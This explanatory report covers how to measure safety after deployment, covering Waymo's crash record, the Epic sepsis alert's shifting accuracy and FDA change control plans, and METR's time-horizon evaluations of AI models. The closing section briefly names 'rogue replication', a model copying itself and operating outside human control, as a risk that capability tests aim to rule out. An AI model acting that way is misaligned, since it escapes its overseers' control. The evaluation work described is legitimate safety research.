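| City | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper limit, compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | under 0.01% | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 158% |

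In Atlanta, the evidence is still compatible with a rate more than 50% higher than that of human drivers, although the zero on the website looks the same as the other two. Waymo (2026) claims statistical significance there only for airbag and injury crashes, which are common enough to compare. Swiss Re's first study similarly found no injury claims, but this became a 92% reduction when the mileage grew.

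Deaths are rarer still. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. An operator would need about 222 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its own rate is lower, or about 350 million miles if one death occurred. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. For rates in that range, the operator would need between 214 and 273 million miles without a death.

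Waymo's total would now meet the requirement if none of those miles had involved a death, but the company counts deaths as serious injuries and does not list them separately. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a significant difference in fatal crashes. The national rate would also be the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

### How many earlier miles still count

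The calculation so far assumes a constant failure rate, but the 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software and more than one generation of hardware. Waymo pools them because smaller groups give less certain results. Waymo notes that researchers studying automatic braking also pool data across manufacturers, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown fast.

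Pooling suits Waymo's aim of measuring how its service as a whole has affected safety, but it is poorly suited to detecting a bad update. Suppose an update doubled the injury crash rate, and the fleet drove 16 million miles with it, about four weeks of driving at the pace Waymo reported in June 2026. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. A separate count for the new version would show about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

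The record is now large enough to assess some recent miles separately. Between the totals published for March and June 2026, Waymo added about 51 million miles and no serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance. By the zero-event bound, Waymo's rate in that quarter was at most about 40% of the human rate. Its lower rate of serious-injury crashes therefore no longer depends on its early miles. But the count for the quarter could still rise, because Waymo lists a case's status as unknown until it obtains the police report. The quarter may also include several software versions.

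In 2025, Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its combined crash comparison because it had driven too little there. The headline figure therefore excluded the first miles in new places, when the developers' assumptions about those places had been tested least. A safety indicator for a new city would have to use that city's own mileage and count events that are more frequent than crashes.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the software version the claim is about. For learned components, Bloomfield and colleagues consider it probably infeasible to use data from previous versions, because nobody can explain how the change affected the model. Under this rule, the mileage count would restart with every retraining, and no version would accumulate enough miles for a claim about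 deaths.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between counting every mile and counting none. Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Kizito Salako, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it for systems that must fail very rarely. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, such as the Beta(1, 1) used for the pedestrian detector. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative method requires only one or two beliefs that an assessor can defend. Of all the distributions consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

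Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to automated cars. The assessor states a confidence *θ*, before road testing, that the car's failure probability per mile is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. The claim to be supported is weaker, namely that the probability is below a limit *p*. If the car then drives *n* miles without a failure, the least favourable prior assumes that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The resulting confidence in the claim is at least

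*θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ⁿ]*

If the limit is the human rate of one death per 74 million miles and the goal is a hundred times stricter, the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence depends on what the assessor believed at the start.

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 384 million |
| 50% | 220 million |
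| 80% | 116 million |
| 90% | 56 million |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the safety goal needs only a quarter of the miles that the zero-event bound requires. The reduction comes entirely from that initial confidence, which therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning, and drawing on experience with similar systems. If the assessor is 90% confident only of a less strict goal, that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, the requirement doubles to about 111 million miles.

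A single death would also change the result greatly. Zhao and colleagues include a lower limit on the failure rate, because even perfect software cannot prevent every mechanical failure, and give one in 10¹⁵ miles as an illustration. With that limit and a prior confidence of 90%, one death would raise the required distance from 56 million to about 1.3 billion miles. The increase is this large because, in the least favourable case, a good car almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

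To deal with an update or a new city, Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns, and let the assessor state a partial belief about how they are related. The simplest such belief is that the new version is no worse than the old. If the assessor is 95% confident that the old version is below the limit, and 90% confident that the update did no harm, the confidence that the new version is below the limit is at least

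*95% + 90% − 100% = 85%*

This guarantee cannot exceed 90%, however many more miles the old version drives. There is therefore no fixed rate for converting old miles into new ones. The value of old miles as evidence depends on how well engineers can support the claim that the change did no harm. When they cannot support it, which is the expected case for retrained networks in the safety case templates, the old miles contribute little. For a new city, the corresponding claim is that its roads are no harder for the car. A map and a test drive can only partly support that claim.

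Later work, which Salako and Muhammad summarise, uses past operation to decide how fast to expand. Bishop and colleagues predict safety only over a finite amount of future driving. In a simple version of their calculation, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the software contains no fault that could kill anyone. After the fleet has driven some distance without a death, the worst-case chance of driving the same distance again without one is 97%. For ten times that distance, it is 93%. This supports growing a fleet in stages, provided that the conditions and the software stay comparable.

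All these calculations treat miles as independent, but thousands of cars share the same software. Koopman and Widen point out that a defective update, or a power cut that disables traffic signals, could cause many severe crashes at once. As with road-user detectors, doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from a clean record, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows this for miles driven. A clean record over a hundred million miles would then be weaker evidence of safety during a power cut than the formula implies.

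### Failing to stop for school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had failed to stop for school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a bus lets children on or off, since a child may cross the road from behind it. The favourable crash record did not reveal this behaviour, because the comparison counts only crashes in which something made contact with a Waymo car that was not parked.

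The failures to stop cannot have injured large numbers of people, because any injuries to children at bus stops would be among Waymo's 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians. Human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes. The crash record provides, however, very little evidence of how dangerous each failure was.

Suppose a fleet has illegally passed 20 stopped buses and hit nobody. (The figures in this example are invented.) By the exact version of the zero-event bound, the probability of hitting a child could still be as high as 14% per pass. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the 20 passes would add only 0.02 expected serious crashes to Waymo's total of three. Even after a thousand passes and one seriously injured child, the reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 93%.

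A more useful metric would be a leading indicator, the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car stops. The developers would have to record every encounter, including those in which the car failed to recognise the bus. If the safety case allowed one violation in a thousand encounters, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the car met that limit.

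Encounters from before a repair would not count towards the 3,000, because the repair was meant to change how the cars behave in them. Miles driven during the summer holiday would add few encounters, because few school buses run then. An operator that repaired its software in June could report millions of miles without a violation by August and still have almost no evidence that the repair worked. Waymo's comparison, which runs to June 2026, includes the six months after its recall, but for the same reasons it cannot show whether the cars now stop for school buses.

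Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Comparing Waymo with them would require the human rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which mileage and police crash records do not contain. Knowing that rate would still not settle whether Waymo's violations are acceptable, because a driver caught passing a stopped bus cannot use other drivers' violations as a defence.

Crash rates also miss other behaviour that causes trouble without a collision. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates regard Waymo's data as incomplete. A car that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without hitting anything, and the crash rate would not include that death.

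### Waymo's acceptance criteria

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough, and evaluates it before releasing a new version. It does not claim that its crash comparison shows this. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how the company constructs the safety case. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. An acceptance criterion defines what would count as meeting the goal, and a validation target is the value the evidence has to reach.

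Favarò and colleagues distinguish three sources of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its hardware and software, behavioural hazards from how the car drives, and in-service operational hazards from running the taxi service. For behavioural hazards, they arrange the acceptance criteria along five dimensions:

- the potential severity of the harm
- the car's role in a conflict, as the one that starts it or the one that responds
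- the driving capability involved
- whether the automated system is working fully
- the level of aggregation, from single situations to overall rates

Under the framework, passing a stopped school bus would count as a conflict that the car starts, with a possibly severe outcome, while the system is working normally. Failing a criterion for that combination could disqualify a software version regardless of its overall crash rate. But the framework does not ensure that anyone has written the right criterion or tested it in enough situations. The recall shows that a release can pass the process and still contain such a fault.

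The 2023 paper describes a method but reports no results, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a given version met its targets. Waymo says that independent analysis of the process is part of its safety case approach. It also uses the crash record as a check after deployment, reasoning that a process that has produced safe releases so far will probably do so again. This is another way to use miles driven by earlier versions, as evidence about the process that approves each version instead of about the current version. The check works for faults that cause enough crashes to affect the record, but not for rare ones such as the failure to stop for buses.

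### Net risk or several criteria

Koopman and Widen argue that automated cars must pose a lower overall risk than human drivers, but that this is not enough. They would also require developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators about individual features, and address ethics and fairness. In one of their hypothetical cases, written almost two years before Waymo's recall, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt the public would accept this, and think it would be reasonable to refuse.

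Koopman and Widen argue that software should be held to the same legal standard as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. Courts judge a driver's conduct in the particular case, and a good record does not excuse running a red light. Koopman and Widen also object to counting only the crashes for which the automated car is to blame. A fleet that other cars often hit from behind may be braking unpredictably, even if the following driver is legally at fault every time. Waymo's comparison includes all crashes regardless of fault, and its relatively small improvement in front-to-rear crashes is visible only for that reason.

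A second concern is that the total may not show where an improvement comes from. A new car with automatic emergency braking could be safer than the average older car without it, even if the self-driving software drives less safely than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. When Swiss Re used the newest human-driven cars as the comparison, the reduction in injury claims shrank by only two percentage points, which partly addresses the concern for Waymo.

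Supporters of the net-risk standard can reply that people also die when safer cars are delayed. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo estimated in June 2026 that its fleet avoids one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, stopping every car for four weeks to repair the school-bus fault would have led to three or four more serious crashes, if people had driven the same miles instead. Those crashes would have hurt real people, even though no one could identify them.

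This is a good argument against grounding a fleet for every fault, but it does not justify leaving a fault in place. Koopman and Widen's best answer is that developers can often remove a pattern of harm at reasonable cost. Instead of grounding the whole fleet or running it with the fault, an operator could keep its cars away from school bus routes for an hour in the morning and afternoon and retain most of the benefit.

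A statistical weakness of their approach is that each added group of people or type of situation has fewer events, so crash data alone can rarely show that none of them is worse off. Waymo's figures show significantly fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which suggests that risk has not shifted onto these groups as a whole. The figures are not enough to draw the same conclusion about children at bus stops or people in wheelchairs. If twenty groups were each tested with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one would on average appear worse off by chance.

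The two positions therefore need different evidence. Crash rates can support a claim about net risk, and after 271.3 million miles they are strong evidence for such a claim about injuries on the streets where Waymo drives. Checking whether the cars follow a rule, such as stopping for school buses, requires a count of violations per encounter, which an operator can collect within one school term and repeat after a software update.

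## A hospital sepsis alert: a changed population and changed treatment

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Two effects distort its metrics. Doctors' suspicions affect the data from which it calculates risk, and a timely warning can prevent the event it predicted. Hospital records are therefore less independent of the software that uses them than Waymo's record, which includes a collision whatever the car's software predicted. Apart from one survey and some invented examples, the evidence about the Epic model comes from the records of working hospitals.

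### The score and the alert

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of the model in 2018. It built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8, and that Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

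The alert is meant to help clinicians identify cases that are hard to spot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Even a correct alert does not serve this purpose if a doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The table below comes from their published counts.

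| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

*sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%*

*positive predictive value = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%*

Both depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the curve, which measures only how well the scores rank patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Michigan team measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

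Part of the difference may come from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise. The Michigan team used public-health surveillance criteria, as well as diagnostic codes that it counted only when clinical signs supported them.

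The patients differ too, since Michigan was not among the three health systems that supplied the training data. In a later study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's result applies to its own patients.

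The Michigan team also looked for patients the alert could have helped. It found 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for 38 patients to find one such patient.

### Alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had become more frequent. They used scores from four health systems, including Michigan, and counted at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6.

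| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains some of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the 43% increase in the number of alerts. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The share rose to 21% because there were also more patients with high scores.

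Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure accuracy. Like the label-free tests for a sign reader, an alert count does not use the true answers, which here are the patients' diagnoses, so it cannot show whether the additional alerts were wrong. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well within the groups with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. An indicator based on the area under the curve, which measures ranking, might therefore have shown no violation while the nurses received far more alerts than before.

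Switching the alerts off was reasonable even without a measurement of their accuracy. Staff were already overstretched. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have led to unsuitable treatment. In hindsight, the data from 2018 and 2019 also suggest that the pause did little harm, since the model had identified few patients with sepsis whom staff were not already treating.

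### Clinicians' suspicions in the record

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00. The order enters the patient's record, the score rises, and the software raises an alert at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An ordinary evaluation counts the alert as a correct warning 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis and had ordered antibiotics before it.

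Epic's first version used antibiotics as an input, so this could happen in practice. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that such data can improve accuracy but may enter the record too late to help. Kamran and colleagues examined how much of the accuracy came from late predictions, using 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of poor circulation) before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers took the first such order as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem.

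| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model and patients. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about the share of all stays that involved sepsis. Staff could therefore learn almost nothing from an alert at that stage about who would develop sepsis.

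The model's use of clinicians' orders explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because less information about the patient is available early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The first cut-off may also be too strict, because the first order in almost half of the sepsis cases was a lactate test, and an alert between this test and the antibiotics could still be useful. But even when the researchers counted all scores until staff ordered antibiotics or fluids, ignoring tests, the area was only 0.55.

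The scoring method may lower the figures further. It uses each stay's highest score in the period examined. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition after 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours, so their scores had more time to peak. This could help explain how a model can rank patients slightly worse than chance.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Such results are compatible with Kamran and colleagues' findings, because an alert that comes after a doctor first suspects sepsis can still speed up treatment by reminding a busy team or calling in a colleague. That benefit would come from the workflow, so the hospital would have to measure it separately from the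 model's ability to predict sepsis.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

A useful alert can have the opposite effect on the metrics. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis under ordinary care, and that the software flags 1,500 patients, including 300 of those 500. The hospital first runs the software silently, recording the alerts without showing them to anyone. Then it shows them to staff, whose early treatment prevents some of the 300 cases. (All figures are invented.)

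| Share of the 300 cases prevented | Sepsis cases recorded | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (silent) | 500 | 60% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Half | 350 | 43% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Four fifths | 260 | 23% | 4% | 0.54 |

The last column treats the alert as a score with only two values. The model flags the same patients in every row. In the last row, it has helped to prevent 240 cases, but the records show 1,440 apparent false alarms and an accuracy barely above chance. If the hospital's safety case required a positive predictive value of at least 15%, the alert would violate this indicator because it had helped to prevent the cases it predicted. Retraining the model on these records would also make it predict a low risk for patients with these symptoms, although they were safe only because staff had treated them.

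Alerts can also make accuracy look better without helping anyone. Many studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose the alert prevents no cases but prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics for 100 flagged patients whose organs are failing for another reason. The records now contain 600 sepsis cases, 400 of them flagged. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 67% and positive predictive value from 20% to 27%, although the only result is 100 unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

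A silent trial before launch avoids both problems. After launch, a hospital could withhold alerts for a random sample of patients, but this is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, wanted to compare two versions silently but could not, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. Instead, they checked whether the rate of recorded sepsis changed when the new version went live, and found no significant difference. This is weak reassurance, because prevented cases and newly labelled ones can cancel out. Their better argument is that these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and changed nothing else in the workflow.

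### Alert burden, response and clinical judgement

Since accuracy is hard to interpret after launch, hospitals also need other indicators. Alert burden, the amount of work that alerts create, is the easiest to measure and is available the same day. Michigan acted on a simpler, qualitative indicator, the nurses' complaints. But complaints also depend on how busy the nurses are, and neither complaints nor alert counts can be used to identify the patients the software missed.

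Reducing the number of alerts is not always an improvement. In an evaluation quoted by EHRIntelligence, raising the alert threshold reduced false alarms but led to too many missed cases and later detection. Hospitals can also suppress repeated alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite a positive predictive value of 60% as a possible balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. Both versions of Epic's model have scored far below that in the Michigan tests.

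Response indicators measure what staff do after an alert, such as how soon they give antibiotics. They come closer to measuring the benefit, but a quick response may only mean the doctor had already decided to treat. A fairer measure is whether patients receive antibiotics earlier than without the alert. One study that Kamran and colleagues cite found no such improvement with the first version of Epic's model. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used emergency department alerts. This is an association across different systems, so it does not show that Epic's model has the same effect.

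Clinicians' judgement can serve as a reference for when a sepsis alert should fire. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert two hours before the patient met the definition would count as early in most evaluations but late by the clinicians' standard. Signs of sepsis are easier to notice in a prepared case than on a crowded ward, so the 7 hours may overstate how early clinicians would act in practice.

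A hospital can combine these indicators by recording, for every alert, whether staff had already ordered tests or treatment, what they did next, and whether a later review found the treatment justified. The share of alerts that led to justified treatment that staff had not already ordered would come closest to measuring how well the model serves its intended use. The hospital would still need to count missed cases separately.

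### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems, using scores calculated in real time between 2023 and 2025. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the alert found 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

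| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Same, before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first had areas between 0.65 and 0.84 and positive predictive values between 7% and 14%. The second row shows the more important improvement, because accuracy now falls only slightly when the researchers exclude predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For correctly flagged patients, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. But staff could see the alerts and may have placed some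 of the orders in response, so the lead time does not show how long the doctors would have taken without the software.

The researchers calculated the 60% without patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available (see the bottom row). If these patients count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Hospitals that run blood tests more slowly would miss more patients, even with the same software.

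The positive predictive values in the table count each visit once. When Wong, Currey and colleagues instead counted individual predictions and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case, compared with 4 to 8 over the whole stay. A hospital that plans to add patients to a watch list can use the whole-stay figure, but one that expects a nurse to come to the bedside at every alert needs the 12-hour figure.

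Results also depend on how researchers evaluate the model. Most studies of such models do not validate them comprehensively, and many evaluate them per patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, from April 2026, found that accuracy and warning time varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. It concluded that a high rate of false positives may limit the model's usefulness unless hospitals choose their thresholds carefully.

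Hospitals cannot simply reuse a threshold from another hospital or from the old version. Michigan's old threshold was 6, and the new version needed 14 there and 37 at Emory for the same sensitivity. The new version could also perform better on average and still miss patients whom the old version flagged correctly. The factory vehicle's retrained network carried the same kind of risk. Evidence about the first version is still relevant because, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025, while 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

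### Change control plans and monitoring

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that often retrains its software would have to apply many times. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance for specified future changes. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

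FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. According to Healthcare Dive, the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan needs no new application for each update.

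A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining if the new version is at least as good as the old one at ranking patients before treatment begins. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. If each hospital adjusts the model to its own patients, the plan would also need a test at each hospital. To guard against gradual decline, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its product with another company's device must use the version from before any changes under that device's plan.

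The plan covers changes to the device, so it would not have covered the change in patients in April 2020, when the software stayed the same. Detecting that kind of change requires monitoring. FDA issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the update procedures in a plan include real-world monitoring and criteria for returning to an earlier version. These are recommendations, but the law allows FDA to set performance requirements in individual plans or to require notification if a device does not work as intended after a change.

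Outside these plans, FDA also proposed in a January 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers describe how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public how to detect and manage declining performance in devices already in use. Neither document legally requires manufacturers to track a metric such as sensitivity.

None of this applies to a sepsis alert unless the alert is legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Under the January 2026 version, supporting time-critical decisions no longer by itself makes software fail one of the criteria for exclusion, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*. Other parts of the guidance still suggest that sepsis alerts are devices. CITI Program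 reports that FDA still lists time-critical alarms, such as those for sepsis, among device functions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* adds that software that predicts cardiovascular risk can become a regulated device if it predicts imminent events. FDA has also said that it will not enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation, but Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) notes that this policy excludes time-critical decisions.

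FDA therefore appears to regard software like Epic's as a device when its purpose is to prompt urgent treatment. But its guidance is not binding, and a change control plan exists only if the manufacturer includes one in an application and FDA authorises it. Hospitals cannot rely on such a plan to decide when to switch an alert off. Wong, Cao and colleagues assign that responsibility to health systems, which need people who can assess an alert quickly and the means to disable it.

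## General-purpose AI models: when tests no longer cover what is tested

Epic's software predicts one condition, so a hospital at least knows which event to count. General-purpose AI models such as Claude and GPT write software, answer medical questions and operate computers, and nobody can list everything people may use them for. Their developers therefore often argue that a model cannot cause a certain severe harm because it is not capable enough. A low score on difficult tasks supports this argument, whereas low recall counts against a pedestrian detector. The dangerous error is therefore a test that underestimates what the model can do.

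### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve, which one can write as

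*success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)*

where *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 1, the curve gives these predictions:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
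| 16 hours | 20% |

The four hours measure task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every four-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

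This spread matters when ruling out a dangerous capability, because two models with the same horizon can benefit differently from repeated attempts. If one model had a 20% chance of success per attempt on every 16-hour task, a person who let it try five times would succeed 67% of the time. If the other could always do a fifth of these tasks and never the rest, further attempts would add nothing.

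### From a horizon to a safety judgement

METR used the metric in this way for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR then estimated the new model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). The estimate fitted the existing trend, and METR knew of no risk-critical change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, so it judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

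The argument uses the horizon to show that the new model is not far ahead of GPT-5, and relies on an earlier judgement about that model. To use the horizon as a safety performance indicator, someone would also have to work out how long a task a model must be able to complete before it could, for instance, automate AI research.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their distribution of difficulty.

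In its February progress report, METR (2026) said the enlarged suite was already nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

Once a model completes most of the tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its success falls to 50%, lies near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and the assumed shape of the curve largely determines where. The invented model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. This puts its horizon at 4 hours with a *β* of 1, but at 5.7 hours with a shallower curve, where *β* is 0.8. METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty that made all the curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models. Correcting this in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

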